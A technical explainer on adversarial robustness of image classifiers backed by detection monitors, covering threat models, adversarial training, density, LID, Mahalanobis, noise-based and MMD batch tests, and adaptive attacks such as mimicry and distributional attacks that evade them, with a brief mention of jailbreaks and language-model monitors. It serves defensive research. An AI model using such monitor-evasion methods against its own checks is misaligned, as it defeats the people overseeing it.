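# Adversarial robustness of classifiers backed by detection layers

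## Crafted inputs, adversarial training and the second layer

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to give correct answers even when someone deliberately alters its inputs to cause errors. Engineers pursue it by training the classifier to withstand such inputs, or by adding a second component, a monitor, that flags suspicious inputs so that the system can refuse them or pass them to a person.

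An attacker can shift the colour values in a picture of a stop sign by amounts too small for a person to notice and cause a road-sign classifier to label it a speed-limit sign. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists misread stop signs among the well-known failures of this kind, along with cars that swerved into oncoming lanes. If a monitor behind the classifier either flags the picture or lets it through, there are four possible outcomes, and how bad each one is for the operator depends on whether anyone tampered with the picture.

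| Classifier's label | Monitor | Cost if the picture is crafted | Cost if the picture is untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | lets it through | none | none |
| Right | flags it | none, the attack fails anyway | harm: a good picture goes unanswered |
| Wrong | flags it | none, the monitor stops the attack | some harm: no answer, though no wrong one either |
| Wrong | lets it through | harm: the attack succeeds | harm: an ordinary error |

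An attacker using a crafted picture succeeds only in the last row, so the same picture has to fool both the classifier and the monitor. The last column shows the monitor's downside for ordinary users.

Altered road signs are a vivid example, but altering them is perhaps not a common crime. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) remarks that real attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars. Spammers and malware writers do have a financial motive, and they also have to get past classifiers.

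In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) leave an image classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to judge its predictions, partly because retraining the classifier may reduce its accuracy on ordinary images. Other monitors examine the classifier's outputs, or a whole batch of inputs at once. A pipeline is any set of classifiers, monitors or filters whose verdicts together determine what happens to a request, such as the filters around a language model.

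### Distances and budgets

A crafted input is one that someone created or altered to make a classifier err. Researchers also call it an adversarial example when it is an image with small changes. An attack is "targeted" if the attacker wants a particular wrong label rather than any wrong label.

A change counts as "small" if it stays within a set distance of the original image. If $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label and $\hat{x}$ the altered version, the attacker may use any $\hat{x}$ whose distance from $x$ is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Carlini and colleagues explain that this assumes a small enough change leaves the true class unchanged, so $y$ is still correct. A large budget breaks the assumption. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) give the limiting case, in which an attacker who may change every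 pixel by more than half the range of pixel values can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, from which no classifier can recover the label.

Most work on images uses one of two distances. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value in the image. The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A colour image stores a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, each a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255 therefore lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to 8 of the 255 steps, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

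A value of ε is meaningful only alongside the distance it limits. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, sets ε at 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels and so 3,072 values. An attacker who changes every value by 8/255 moves the photograph an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. Conversely, an attacker who stays within the ℓ2 limit could change a single value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the leaderboard halves the ℓ∞ limit to 4/255.

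Real attackers don't have to respect these limits. A malware author only needs the altered program to still do its damage, however many bytes have changed. Carlini and colleagues call the fixed-distance setting highly limited, but defend it because a system that fails against tiny, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones. However, a system that withstands the tiny changes may still fail when attackers have more freedom.

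### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, written θ, so that its average loss on the training images becomes small. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the network puts less probability on the correct label. Adversarial training replaces each image by the worst version of it that the budget allows. Mądry and colleagues write this as a min-max problem:

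$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the image, $S$ is the set of changes within the budget, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and their labels.

The inner step, the maximum, is an attack that holds the weights fixed and looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The search starts from a random point within the budget. At each step, it works out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, moves every value slightly in that direction, and cuts back any change that exceeds the budget. Researchers call this procedure projected gradient descent (PGD). For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps, each moving pixel values by 2 levels, with a budget of 8 levels.

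The outer step, the minimum, is ordinary training on the crafted images. It holds them fixed, keeps their original correct labels, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them. Once the weights change, these images are no longer the worst, so the inner step has to start again for the next round. With seven moves in the attack, each adjustment of the weights needs eight gradient computations, where ordinary training needs one.

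If the inner maximum were computed exactly, a small value of the whole expression would guarantee a small loss under every allowed change. But the search stops at a local maximum, which may not be the largest, so there is no such guarantee. Measuring robustness has the same problem. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly under all allowed changes, and Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is intractable in general. Researchers instead report the share that stays correct under the strongest attack they tried, which is an upper bound that a better attack could lower. The leaderboard from Croce and colleagues runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that survived the earlier ones, and counts an image as lost as soon as one attack succeeds.

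### Risk with and without a reject option

A monitor changes what counts as success, and the definitions have to change with it. Those in Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, do this cleanly. For a classifier $f$ with no monitor, the robust risk at budget ε is the share of inputs for which some allowed alteration produces a wrong label:

$$R_{\text{adv}}^{\varepsilon}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat{x})\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(\hat{x})\neq y\}\Big]$$

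The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is the chosen distance. Robust risk is one minus the exact robust accuracy.

Now treat classifier and monitor together as a single system $f$, which outputs either a label or the symbol ⊥ for "rejected". The robust risk with detection is

$$R_{\text{adv-det}}^{\varepsilon}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat{x})\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq y \;\text{ or }\; f(\hat{x})\notin\{y,\bot\}\}\Big]$$

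The system fails on an input if it rejects or mislabels the clean version, or if it mislabels any allowed alteration without rejecting it. Rejecting an altered version counts the same as labeling it correctly.

That last rule gives a system that rejects every input a risk of one. Without it, such a system would have a risk of zero despite being useless. The first condition in the braces adds only the clean images that the system rejects. The second condition already covers clean images that the system mislabels, because the unaltered image lies within its own budget.

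Suppose that, out of 1,000 clean test images, a system mislabels 40 and rejects another 50. An attacker can alter a further 210 so that they pass the monitor and receive a wrong label. The robust risk with detection is then 300 in 1,000, or 30%. Even if the monitor stopped every attack, the 50 rejected clean images would keep the risk at 5% or above.

Under this definition, a system scores perfectly if it accepts the exact clean image and rejects everything near it, even though a user with a slightly noisy camera would never get an answer. Carlini and colleagues raise the same concern, writing that in some settings a defence may refuse crafted inputs but must still classify merely noisy ones.

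### Thresholds and error rates

Most monitors score each input, with higher scores for more suspicious ones, and flag it when the score reaches a threshold. In Vashagh and Razavi-Far's design, the score is one minus the probability that the verifier gives to the class the classifier outputs. If the classifier outputs "cat" and the verifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.1. The researchers set a separate threshold for each predicted class at the 95th percentile of the scores of held-out clean images, so the monitor flags about one clean image in twenty.

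The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs that the monitor flags. The miss rate is the share of inputs it should flag but does not. Moving the threshold trades one against the other, as in these invented counts for 1,000 legitimate and 100 crafted images:

| Threshold | Legitimate images flagged | False-positive rate | Crafted images missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 20% | 5 | 5% |
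| 0.7 | 50 | 5% | 20 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1% | 45 | 45% |

The AUC, or "area under the curve", summarises a monitor's performance across all thresholds in a single number. The curve plots the share of crafted images caught against the false-positive rate. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen crafted image scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Joining the points from the counts above with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.94. Despite this high AUC, the monitor misses nearly half of the crafted images if its operator can tolerate a false-positive rate of only 1%.

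For this reason, much recent work fixes the false-positive rate first. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets a target of 2% on clean images. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which studies monitors that read a language model's internal state, uses 5% for comparison with earlier evaluations and 1% because it is closer to deployment, where someone has to deal with every false alarm.

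Such figures can change a great deal with the mix of inputs and the choice of which crafted inputs to count. Precision, the share of alarms that are genuine, depends on how common attacks are. At the 0.7 threshold in the table, the monitor's precision is 94% when half the inputs are crafted, but below 2% when one in a thousand is. Vashagh and Razavi-Far count only images that the classifier got right before the attack and wrong after it. A test that also counts altered images the classifier still labels correctly measures a different quantity, even if the name is similar.

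For monitors that judge a whole batch, the counterpart to the share caught is test power, the probability that the statistical test raises an alarm when the batch contains crafted inputs.

### What the attacker knows

Each of these rates depends on the monitor, on how the attacker made the crafted inputs, and above all on what the attacker knew. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge.

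An attacker with zero knowledge does not know that a monitor exists and attacks only the classifier. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the type of monitor and how its owner trained it, but has neither the trained monitor nor the exact training data. This attacker can train a substitute monitor on similar data, craft inputs against it, and hope that they also work against the real one. An attacker with perfect knowledge also has the monitor's parameters and can search directly for a change to the input that defeats both the classifier and the monitor.

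*USAD* (2026), which proposes a statistical detector, gives an example of the full-knowledge search. The search maximises the classifier's loss minus the detector's statistic, within the budget, so an alteration that fools the classifier but triggers the detector scores poorly. In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) instead add a loss for fooling the classifier to a loss for passing the detector, and warn that the two can pull the search in different directions.

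An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the whole defence, including its monitors. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds the condition that the attacker starts after the defence is completely specified and is limited only by the stated rules of the test, such as the budget. If the defender then changes the monitor, the earlier attack no longer counts as adaptive and the test has to begin again.

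The assumption that the attacker knows so much comes from cryptography, where Kerckhoffs' principle holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about its design is public. Carlini and colleagues allow the defender a secret if, like a key, it is easy to replace after a leak and impossible to extract by querying the system. They regard success against an unaware attacker as a bare minimum that is no evidence of robustness to stronger attacks. They report that Carlini and Wagner regret not making this explicit in 2017, since later papers cited their work to justify testing only against unaware attackers.

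Tests with an unaware attacker can still answer the narrower question of whether a monitor consistently covers even published jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a language model's safeguards. *Beyond AUROC* deliberately considers an attacker who submits these prompts. A monitor that fails against this attacker needs no further testing.

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one may only mean that the search was poor, however much the attacker knows. Some defences, for example, distort the gradients that guide the search without eliminating the crafted inputs that fool the system.

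This leaves three questions about classifiers with a second layer. First, adversarial training changes both the classifier and the inputs that fool it, so does it leave crafted inputs detectable? Second, how does the robustness of one classifier relate to that of a pipeline? Tramèr proved that detection at budget ε and correct classification at ε/2 are equivalent, given unlimited computing time. Third, how can anyone test a pipeline when the attack that matters is one designed by an attacker who has already seen it?

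## Statistical monitors for single inputs and for batches

A statistical monitor computes a number from an input or a batch of inputs, and this number should differ between tampered and clean inputs. Some monitors measure how far an input lies from the training data, or how the classifier's scores respond to added noise. Others compare a whole batch with images known to be clean, or compare one user's successive queries. Most detect adversarial inputs from an attacker who ignores the monitor. Few have withstood an attacker who also tries to evade the monitor, though the most recent batch test has kept some of its detection power.

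### Distance from the training data

An image classifier processes a picture $x$ in layers. The last hidden layer outputs a list of numbers called features, written $h(x)$, and the final layer uses them to compute a score for each class. Pictures of similar objects tend to have similar features, so most monitors measure distances between features rather than between pixels.

Feinman and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, used kernel density estimation, which scores how crowded the neighbourhood of an input is. If the classifier outputs class $t$, the score is an average over the training images $X_t$ of that class:

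$$\mathrm{KDE}(x)=\frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s\in X_t}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert h(x)-h(s)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)$$

A training image whose features are identical to the input's contributes 1 to the input's density. With σ = 1, an image at distance 1 contributes 0.37 and an image at distance 3 about 0.0001, so the density depends almost entirely on close neighbours. The monitor flags an input whose density falls below a threshold. If someone alters a picture of a dog until the classifier outputs "cat", its features should be unlike those of real cats, so its density should be low.

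Carlini and Wagner found that treating low density as a sign of tampering works on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, if the attacker is unaware of the detector. It does not work at all on CIFAR-10, where the crafted photograph had a higher density than the original in 80% of cases.

They then attacked the MNIST version directly, adding a penalty to the attacker's loss until the crafted digit had a higher density than half of the training images. The attack succeeded, but the average ℓ2 change rose from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice something wrong. An attacker who had only 5% of the training data, none of it used by the defender, did equally well.

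Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates in how many directions the data spread out around an input. On a line, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours within it. On a plane it multiplies the number by four, and in $d$ dimensions by $2^d$, so the rate of growth reveals the dimension. If $r_i(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to its $i$-th nearest neighbour in a sample of clean data, the usual estimate from $k$ neighbours is

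$$\mathrm{LID}(x)=-\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\Big)^{-1}$$

Three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give a local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of 1.4. Neighbours at 3.2, 3.6 and 4 give 9.1 because their distances are nearly equal.

Ma and colleagues (2018) proposed using local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) to detect crafted inputs, in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*. The idea is that clean images lie on a low-dimensional surface in feature space, while crafted ones lie slightly off it, with neighbours about equally far away in many directions. *USAD* cites their finding that LID is higher around crafted inputs than around normal ones. The monitor computes LID at several layers and combines the values with a small classifier trained on clean and crafted examples, so it depends on which attacks produced the crafted examples.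 *Obfuscated Gradients* reported that LID missed crafted images that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence, even though the attack was not designed to evade the monitor.

Lee and colleagues (2018) took a simpler view of the features in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They describe each class $c$ by the mean $\mu_c$ of its clean features, and the spread around the means by a single covariance matrix Σ for all classes. The monitor's score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

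$$M(x)=\min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

Unlike Euclidean distance, Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much clean features vary in each direction. A deviation of 5 adds 25/100 = 0.25 to the score along a direction with variance 100, but 25 along a direction with variance 1. Crafted inputs should score high because they deviate in directions where clean features hardly vary.

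The score assumes that the features of each class form one oval cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. If front and side views of cars form two separate clusters, the class mean may lie in the gap between them. An input with features at that mean would get the lowest possible score, even though no clean image has such features.

Density, LID and Mahalanobis distance also share a more serious weakness, which is that a single search can defeat both the classifier and the monitor. An attacker who wants a dog labelled "cat" can alter the picture until its features lie among those of real cats, where the classifier outputs "cat" and all three scores look normal. This works only if a small change in the pixels can move the features a long way. That is usually true of classifiers with ordinary training, and adversarial training tries to prevent it.

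### How class scores shift under noise

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds Are Odd*, built a monitor on the idea that random noise partly undoes adversarial changes to an input, so the correct class regains some of its score. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, explain the test and re-evaluate it on CIFAR-10.

Let $f_y(x)$ be the classifier's score for class $y$, before it converts the scores to probabilities, and let $\hat{y}$ be the class with the highest score. For every other class $y$, the monitor adds noise $\delta$ and measures how far $y$ catches up with $\hat{y}$:

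$$g_y(x,\delta)=\big[f_y(x+\delta)-f_{\hat{y}}(x+\delta)\big]-\big[f_y(x)-f_{\hat{y}}(x)\big]$$

Suppose an image scores 12 for "cat" and 9 for "dog", and a noisy copy scores 10.5 and 10. The lead of "cat" shrinks from 3 to 0.5, so $g$ is 2.5 for "dog". Noise also shifts the scores of clean images, by amounts that depend on the pair of classes. The monitor therefore subtracts the mean shift of clean images for that pair and divides by the standard deviation. It averages the result over many noisy copies, 256 per image in this experiment, and flags the image if the average for any class exceeds its threshold. That class also serves as the predicted correct label.

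Roth and colleagues reported that the test caught 99% of crafted images at a false-positive rate of 1%. Hosseini and colleagues tried three attacks on it, all with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on pixel values from −1 to 1. Each attack fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time. The ordinary attack does not try to evade the monitor. Another, which Roth and colleagues had suggested, searches for a change that still fools the classifier when noise is added. The mimicry attack makes the image's scores, with and without noise, resemble the average scores of clean images from the class the attacker wants. The table gives the true-positive rate, which is one minus the miss rate, at a false-positive rate of 5%.

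| Noise scale | Ordinary attack | Attack that allows for noise | Mimicry attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 55.4% | 51.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 98.4% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 88.2% | 0.0% |

The test still caught between about half and nine tenths of the images crafted by the attack that accounts for noise, which a defender could have mistaken for robustness. It caught at most 2.2% of the images crafted by the mimicry attack, less than the 5% of clean images it flags.

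The result in the last row is odd, because noise at a scale of 10 wipes out the picture, so the noisy scores can hardly depend on the image. The test presumably succeeds because the crafted image's scores are unusual even without noise. That would be consistent with the ordinary attack in this experiment, which aimed for very confident wrong labels.

Hosseini and colleagues also replaced the fixed rule with a small neural network trained on the scores of clean and crafted images. At the same false-positive rate, it caught at least 99.0% of ordinary crafted images but at most 1.6% of mimicry images. When they trained it on mimicry images, it caught 62.7% of them, but an attack aimed at the new detector cut that rate to 1.7%. After repeated rounds of attack and retraining, the final detector caught 2.9%. Their explanation is that a classifier can be accurate without its scores having the noise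 pattern the monitor relies on, so an attacker can imitate the pattern and still get the image mislabeled.

Feinman and colleagues proposed another monitor that puts the randomness inside the network. It runs the network repeatedly with different random sets of units switched off, and flags the input if the outputs vary too much. Against an attacker unaware of the monitor, Carlini and Wagner measured detection rates of 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Their first tailored attack failed, as the monitor still caught 60% of the crafted images. They traced the failure to the attack's loss function, whose values varied too widely for the search to balance against the size of the change. They then defeated the monitor with a different loss function.

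### Testing a batch against clean images

An operator can monitor queries in batches by collecting, say, 50 at a time and comparing them with a reference set of clean images. A two-sample test checks whether the two sets could plausibly come from the same distribution. This may reveal a deviation that is too small to be conclusive in one image but is shared by many.

The most common measure of the difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel $k(a,b)$, a function that gives the similarity of two inputs. A Gaussian kernel, for example, gives 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. If $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from the clean distribution, and $y$ and $y'$ from the distribution of the queries, then

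$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

The formula adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If the distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. For suitable kernels, including the Gaussian, the result is zero only if the distributions are the same. In practice, the operator estimates each average from the available pairs of images.

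Such an estimate is almost never exactly zero, even for clean queries, so the operator needs to know how large it can get by chance. A permutation test can show this without assuming a particular distribution for the data. The operator pools the two sets, randomly splits them into a "reference" and a "query" set of the original sizes, and recomputes the statistic. Repeating this many times shows how unusual the original value is.

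As a made-up example, suppose each image is a single number, the reference set is 1, 2, 3, 4 and the queries are 6, 7, 8, 9. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the kernel be $k(a,b)=ab$. The formula reduces to the squared difference between the two averages, (7.5 − 2.5)² = 25.

There are 70 ways to split eight numbers into two labelled sets of four. Only two of them, the original split and the same split with the sets swapped, give a value of 25 or more. If the queries were clean, the probability of a value this extreme would be 2/70, or 2.9%, so a test at the 5% level raises an alarm.

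If 4 and 6 trade places, the reference set is 1, 2, 3, 6 and the queries are 4, 7, 8, 9. The averages are 3 and 7, and the statistic is 16. Four arrangements reach at least that value: this one, the earlier one and their mirror images. The probability is 4/70, or 5.7%, so the test raises no alarm at the 5% level. With only three numbers in each set there are 20 arrangements, and the mirror image always ties with the original. The probability can never fall below 2/20, or 10%, so no data could raise an alarm at that level.

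Real batches have too many possible arrangements to list, so *USAD* uses 100 random shuffles and counts the original arrangement as one more. It raises an alarm at the 5% level only if at most five of these 101 arrangements, including the original, have a value at least as high as the original's.

The false-alarm rate follows from symmetry. If the queries are clean, the labels "reference" and "query" are arbitrary, and the original arrangement is as likely as any shuffle to produce one of the highest values. At most 5% of clean windows therefore raise an alarm, whichever kernel or statistic the operator uses. This guarantee requires that the reference images represent clean traffic. It does not cover the test's power, which the experiments below measure.

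With the product kernel in the example, the statistic depends only on averages. A batch of queries with values 0, 0, 5 and 5 has the same average as the reference set 1, 2, 3, 4, so the statistic would be zero despite the different spread. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD captures such a difference in principle, but the signal may be too weak to detect with few images.

### Early results and their re-evaluation

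Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, applied this kind of test to MNIST digits, Android apps and breast cancer data. They argued that a classifier does well on data that resemble its training data, so the inputs it gets wrong must follow a different distribution. They concluded that a test that can detect any difference between two distributions, given enough data, must also be able to detect adversarial inputs.

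One study tested batches of crafted inputs against clean ones, using a Gaussian kernel on the inputs themselves. It counted an attack as confidently detected at a given batch size if all 200 repetitions raised an alarm. For most combinations of data and attack, about 50 crafted inputs were enough. One attack that changed only about 20 pixels per digit needed 100. An attack on decision trees that changed about one pixel escaped detection even with 500 digits in the batch. Clean batches passed the test about 95% of the time, as expected at the 5% significance level.

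The attacks in these experiments were fairly simple. Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with their own attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces the chosen wrong label. The MMD test did not detect the attack in 100 MNIST digits or in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the entire test set, even though the attacker had not tried to evade it. Even if crafted images follow a different distribution, as Grosse and colleagues argued, the difference can be too small for this test to detect in any batch an operator could realistically collect.

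Grosse and colleagues had proposed a complementary method for single inputs, in which the classifier learns an extra class for crafted inputs. On MNIST, it caught 98.5% of the digits Carlini and Wagner crafted without accounting for the defense. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained classifier directly, they succeeded every time, and the average ℓ2 change needed rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. Grosse and colleagues later added a note conceding that such attacks defeat their method, though the attacks require more computation.

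Carlini and Wagner re-tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than believed, even against a strong attack by someone unaware of the detector. One of the six, a second network that reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of the images from two older attacks. With the stronger attack, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images. Attacks tailored to each detector defeated all ten. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data such as MNIST.

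Some of the signals were artifacts of a particular dataset. One detector used principal component analysis, which re-expresses images as combinations of patterns ordered by how much of the variation they explain. Adversarial MNIST digits contained more of the lowest-ranked patterns than clean ones did. Carlini and Wagner found that these patterns consist almost entirely of border pixels, which are nearly always zero in MNIST because its makers centred each digit on a blank background. Typical attacks altered the border, which made them detectable. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and the difference between adversarial and clean images disappeared there.

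They concluded from MMD's failure that statistical tests would need significant modification to detect crafted inputs. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, proposed three modifications. They replaced the Gaussian kernel with one computed by a deep network, because they considered the Gaussian too limited. They chose the new kernel to maximise the test's power, a step earlier work had neglected. Because crafted images may not be independent, for instance if an attacker derives several from one photograph, they also used a resampling method that allows for dependence. With these changes, their test, SAMMD, distinguished crafted from natural data.

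### Comparing spread as well as averages

SAMMD still needs fairly large batches, which *USAD* attributes to what MMD measures. The kernel maps each image to a point in an abstract space, and MMD is the distance between the two sets' average points. Crafted images may have nearly the same average as clean ones and differ mainly in how widely their features scatter or how unstable the features are. *USAD* therefore adds two statistics to detect these differences.

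Variance discrepancy (VD) compares how widely the features scatter in each set. For one set, the spread is

$$V=\mathbb{E}[\ell(h(x),h(x))]-\mathbb{E}[\ell(h(x),h(x'))]$$

where $\ell$ is a Gaussian kernel on the features. The first term is always 1, because every image is identical to itself, so $V$ is one minus the average similarity of two different images. VD is the squared difference between the spreads of the two sets. If two clean images have an average similarity of 0.7 and two queries only 0.4, the spreads are 0.3 and 0.6 and VD is 0.09. The statistic responds equally to queries that are more scattered than clean images and to queries that are more tightly packed.

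Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) uses the same idea as the noise test of Roth and colleagues, that crafted images tend to lie close to a boundary between classes, where a little noise changes the features a lot. For each image, the method makes 200 copies, adding noise with a standard deviation of 1/255 to each pixel value, and computes the covariance matrix of their features, which records how strongly the features vary and in which directions. PCD is the MMD between the matrices of the reference images and those of the queries.

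The combined statistic weights the two according to how much they vary and overlap on clean data:

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}\mathrm{VD}&\mathrm{PCD}\end{pmatrix}\,\hat{\Sigma}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}\mathrm{VD}\\ \mathrm{PCD}\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix $\hat{\Sigma}$ comes from repeated comparisons of clean batches with other clean batches. A permutation test on $T$ sets the threshold.

The main experiment uses ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on CIFAR-10. The researchers attacked all 10,000 test images using projected gradient descent with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, kept the crafted images that fooled the network, and drew query batches from them. Each number below is the test power at the 5% level, averaged over 1,000 repetitions, for batches that contain only crafted images. In the last column, the attacker knows the test and tries to keep the combined statistic low.

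| Batch size | SAMMD | PCD | VD | Combined | Combined, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.292 | 0.486 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.818 |
| 20 | 0.486 | 0.828 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| 30 | 0.650 | 0.958 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 50 | 0.832 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Against an attacker unaware of the detectors, PCD adds no visible power to VD. It becomes useful when the attacker adapts. At batch size 10, an attack aimed at VD alone cut VD's power from 1.000 to 0.186, whereas an attack aimed at PCD cut PCD's power only from 0.486 to 0.388. An attacker can fairly easily restore the normal scatter of the features, but finds it harder to make images that stay stable under noise and still fool the classifier.

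Smaller changes are harder to detect. With a budget of 1/255 and 50 images per batch, the combined test caught only 29.8% of batches from AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, and SAMMD caught 16.0%.

The adaptive results depend heavily on how hard the attacker searches. Iterative attacks in the paper's setup are limited to five steps, fewer than the seven that Mądry and colleagues used just to train their CIFAR-10 classifier. In a separate experiment, the researchers ran an adaptive attack in Carlini and Wagner's style for 200 steps per image. The combined test then caught 44.8% of batches of 50, compared with a power of 1.000 in the table. A recent monitor for single inputs caught nothing under the same kind of attack. The five-step attacks have a fixed budget, while the 200-step attack looks for the smallest change, so the number of steps may not explain all of the batch test's drop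 in power.

Kaya and colleagues (2022) had already attacked this kind of defence in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*. Their attack crafts images so that, as a group, their features follow the same distribution as those of clean images at every layer of the network at once. They reported that it evaded batch tests and several monitors for single inputs. The attacker in such a test controls the whole batch, which makes the distribution easier to shape, whereas on a busy service other people's queries would fill most of the window.

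### What a batch alarm leaves open

Those other queries also make detection harder. *USAD* mixes crafted and clean images in windows of 50, with the same budget of 4/255. The table shows how often each test raised an alarm.

| Share of clean images in the window | SAMMD | VD | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.828 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 40% | 0.344 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 60% | 0.196 | 0.998 | 0.900 |
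| 80% | 0.052 | 0.778 | 0.350 |
| 100% (false alarms) | 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.038 |

The combined test always raised an alarm on ten crafted images alone, but only 35% of the time when they were mixed with forty clean ones, making the window 80% clean. VD alone did better on the mixed window, at 77.8%, because PCD had almost no signal left and mainly added noise to the combined test. But VD alone is easier to evade, so an operator has to choose between the two tests before knowing whether the attacker will adapt or simply send few crafted images.

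Larger windows help up to a point. Both differences shrink in proportion to the share of crafted images, so halving that share requires about four times as much data for the same power. The data that counts is the effective sample size $nm/(n+m)$, for $n$ reference images and $m$ queries. With 100 reference images, enlarging the window from 50 queries to 1,000 raises the effective sample size only from 33 to 91, and no window can raise it above 100. An operator who wants to find rare attacks therefore has to enlarge the reference set too.

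In a further experiment with 100 reference images and the larger budget of 8/255, increasing the number of queries from 50 to 1,000 raised the combined test's power from 0.650 to 0.961 when 10% of the queries were crafted, and from 0.150 to 0.396 when 5% were. When 1% were crafted, the alarm rate never exceeded 0.089, barely above the false alarm rate.

An alarm also doesn't prove an attack. The permutation test limits false alarms only when clean queries follow the same distribution as the reference images. New cameras, a change of season or a different group of users can all break that condition, and the test then detects a real but harmless difference. In early experiments by Grosse and colleagues, the MMD between two clean samples of MNIST digits was 0.105. A weak attack raised it to 0.281, but just mirroring the digits raised it to 0.306.

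*USAD* measures the effect of a milder shift with CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of photographs made to resemble CIFAR-10. PCD raised an alarm on 7.8% of these clean batches and VD on 9.8%, instead of the intended 5%. After the researchers raised the thresholds until only 1% of CIFAR-10.1 batches caused an alarm, both statistics still caught more than 99% of the batches crafted at a budget of 4/255. An operator with examples of the harmless shifts they expect can adjust the thresholds in the same way, but the new thresholds carry no guarantee for other shifts.

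The alarm also does not identify the crafted inputs. Grosse and colleagues named this as the main limitation of statistical tests and added an extra class to the classifier to address it. *USAD* partly addresses it by splitting VD and PCD into contributions from each query, so that an operator can inspect the largest contributors first. The guaranteed false-alarm rate still applies only to the whole window. *USAD* suggests using an alarm to slow down the source of the traffic, switch on more resource-intensive defences, or call in a person. Refusing every query in the window would also block ordinary users whose queries arrived at the same time.

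### Similar queries from one user

Stateful detection keeps a history for each user, whereas the monitors described so far examine the content of inputs and ignore who sent them. It targets attackers who can't compute gradients because they don't have the classifier's weights. These attackers have to learn from the classifier's outputs, so they send an image, change it slightly, see how the output changes, and repeat this hundreds or thousands of times. Each query can look harmless by itself, but together they form a long series of near-copies.

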